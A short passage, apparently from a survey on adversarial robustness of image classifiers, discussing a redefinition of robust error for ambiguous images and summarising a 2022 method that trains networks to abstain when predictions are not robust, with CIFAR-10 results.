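The redefinition removes the conflict caused by ambiguous images, whose label probabilities change gradually. It does little for separated classes, because if each image's label is certain and stays the same within ε, C is zero and the two errors are identical.

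Merkli et al. (2022), in *Just Avoid Robust Inaccuracy*, seek robustness only where a network is accurate. They train it to avoid predictions that are robust but wrong, have it abstain when a prediction is not robust, and use these abstentions to combine several models. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, this raised the robust accuracy of an existing model from 26.2% to 87.8%, and its ordinary accuracy from 97.8% to 98.0%. That radius is an eighth of the usual 8/255, so the result does not show whether the method would avoid a loss of accuracy at the larger radius.
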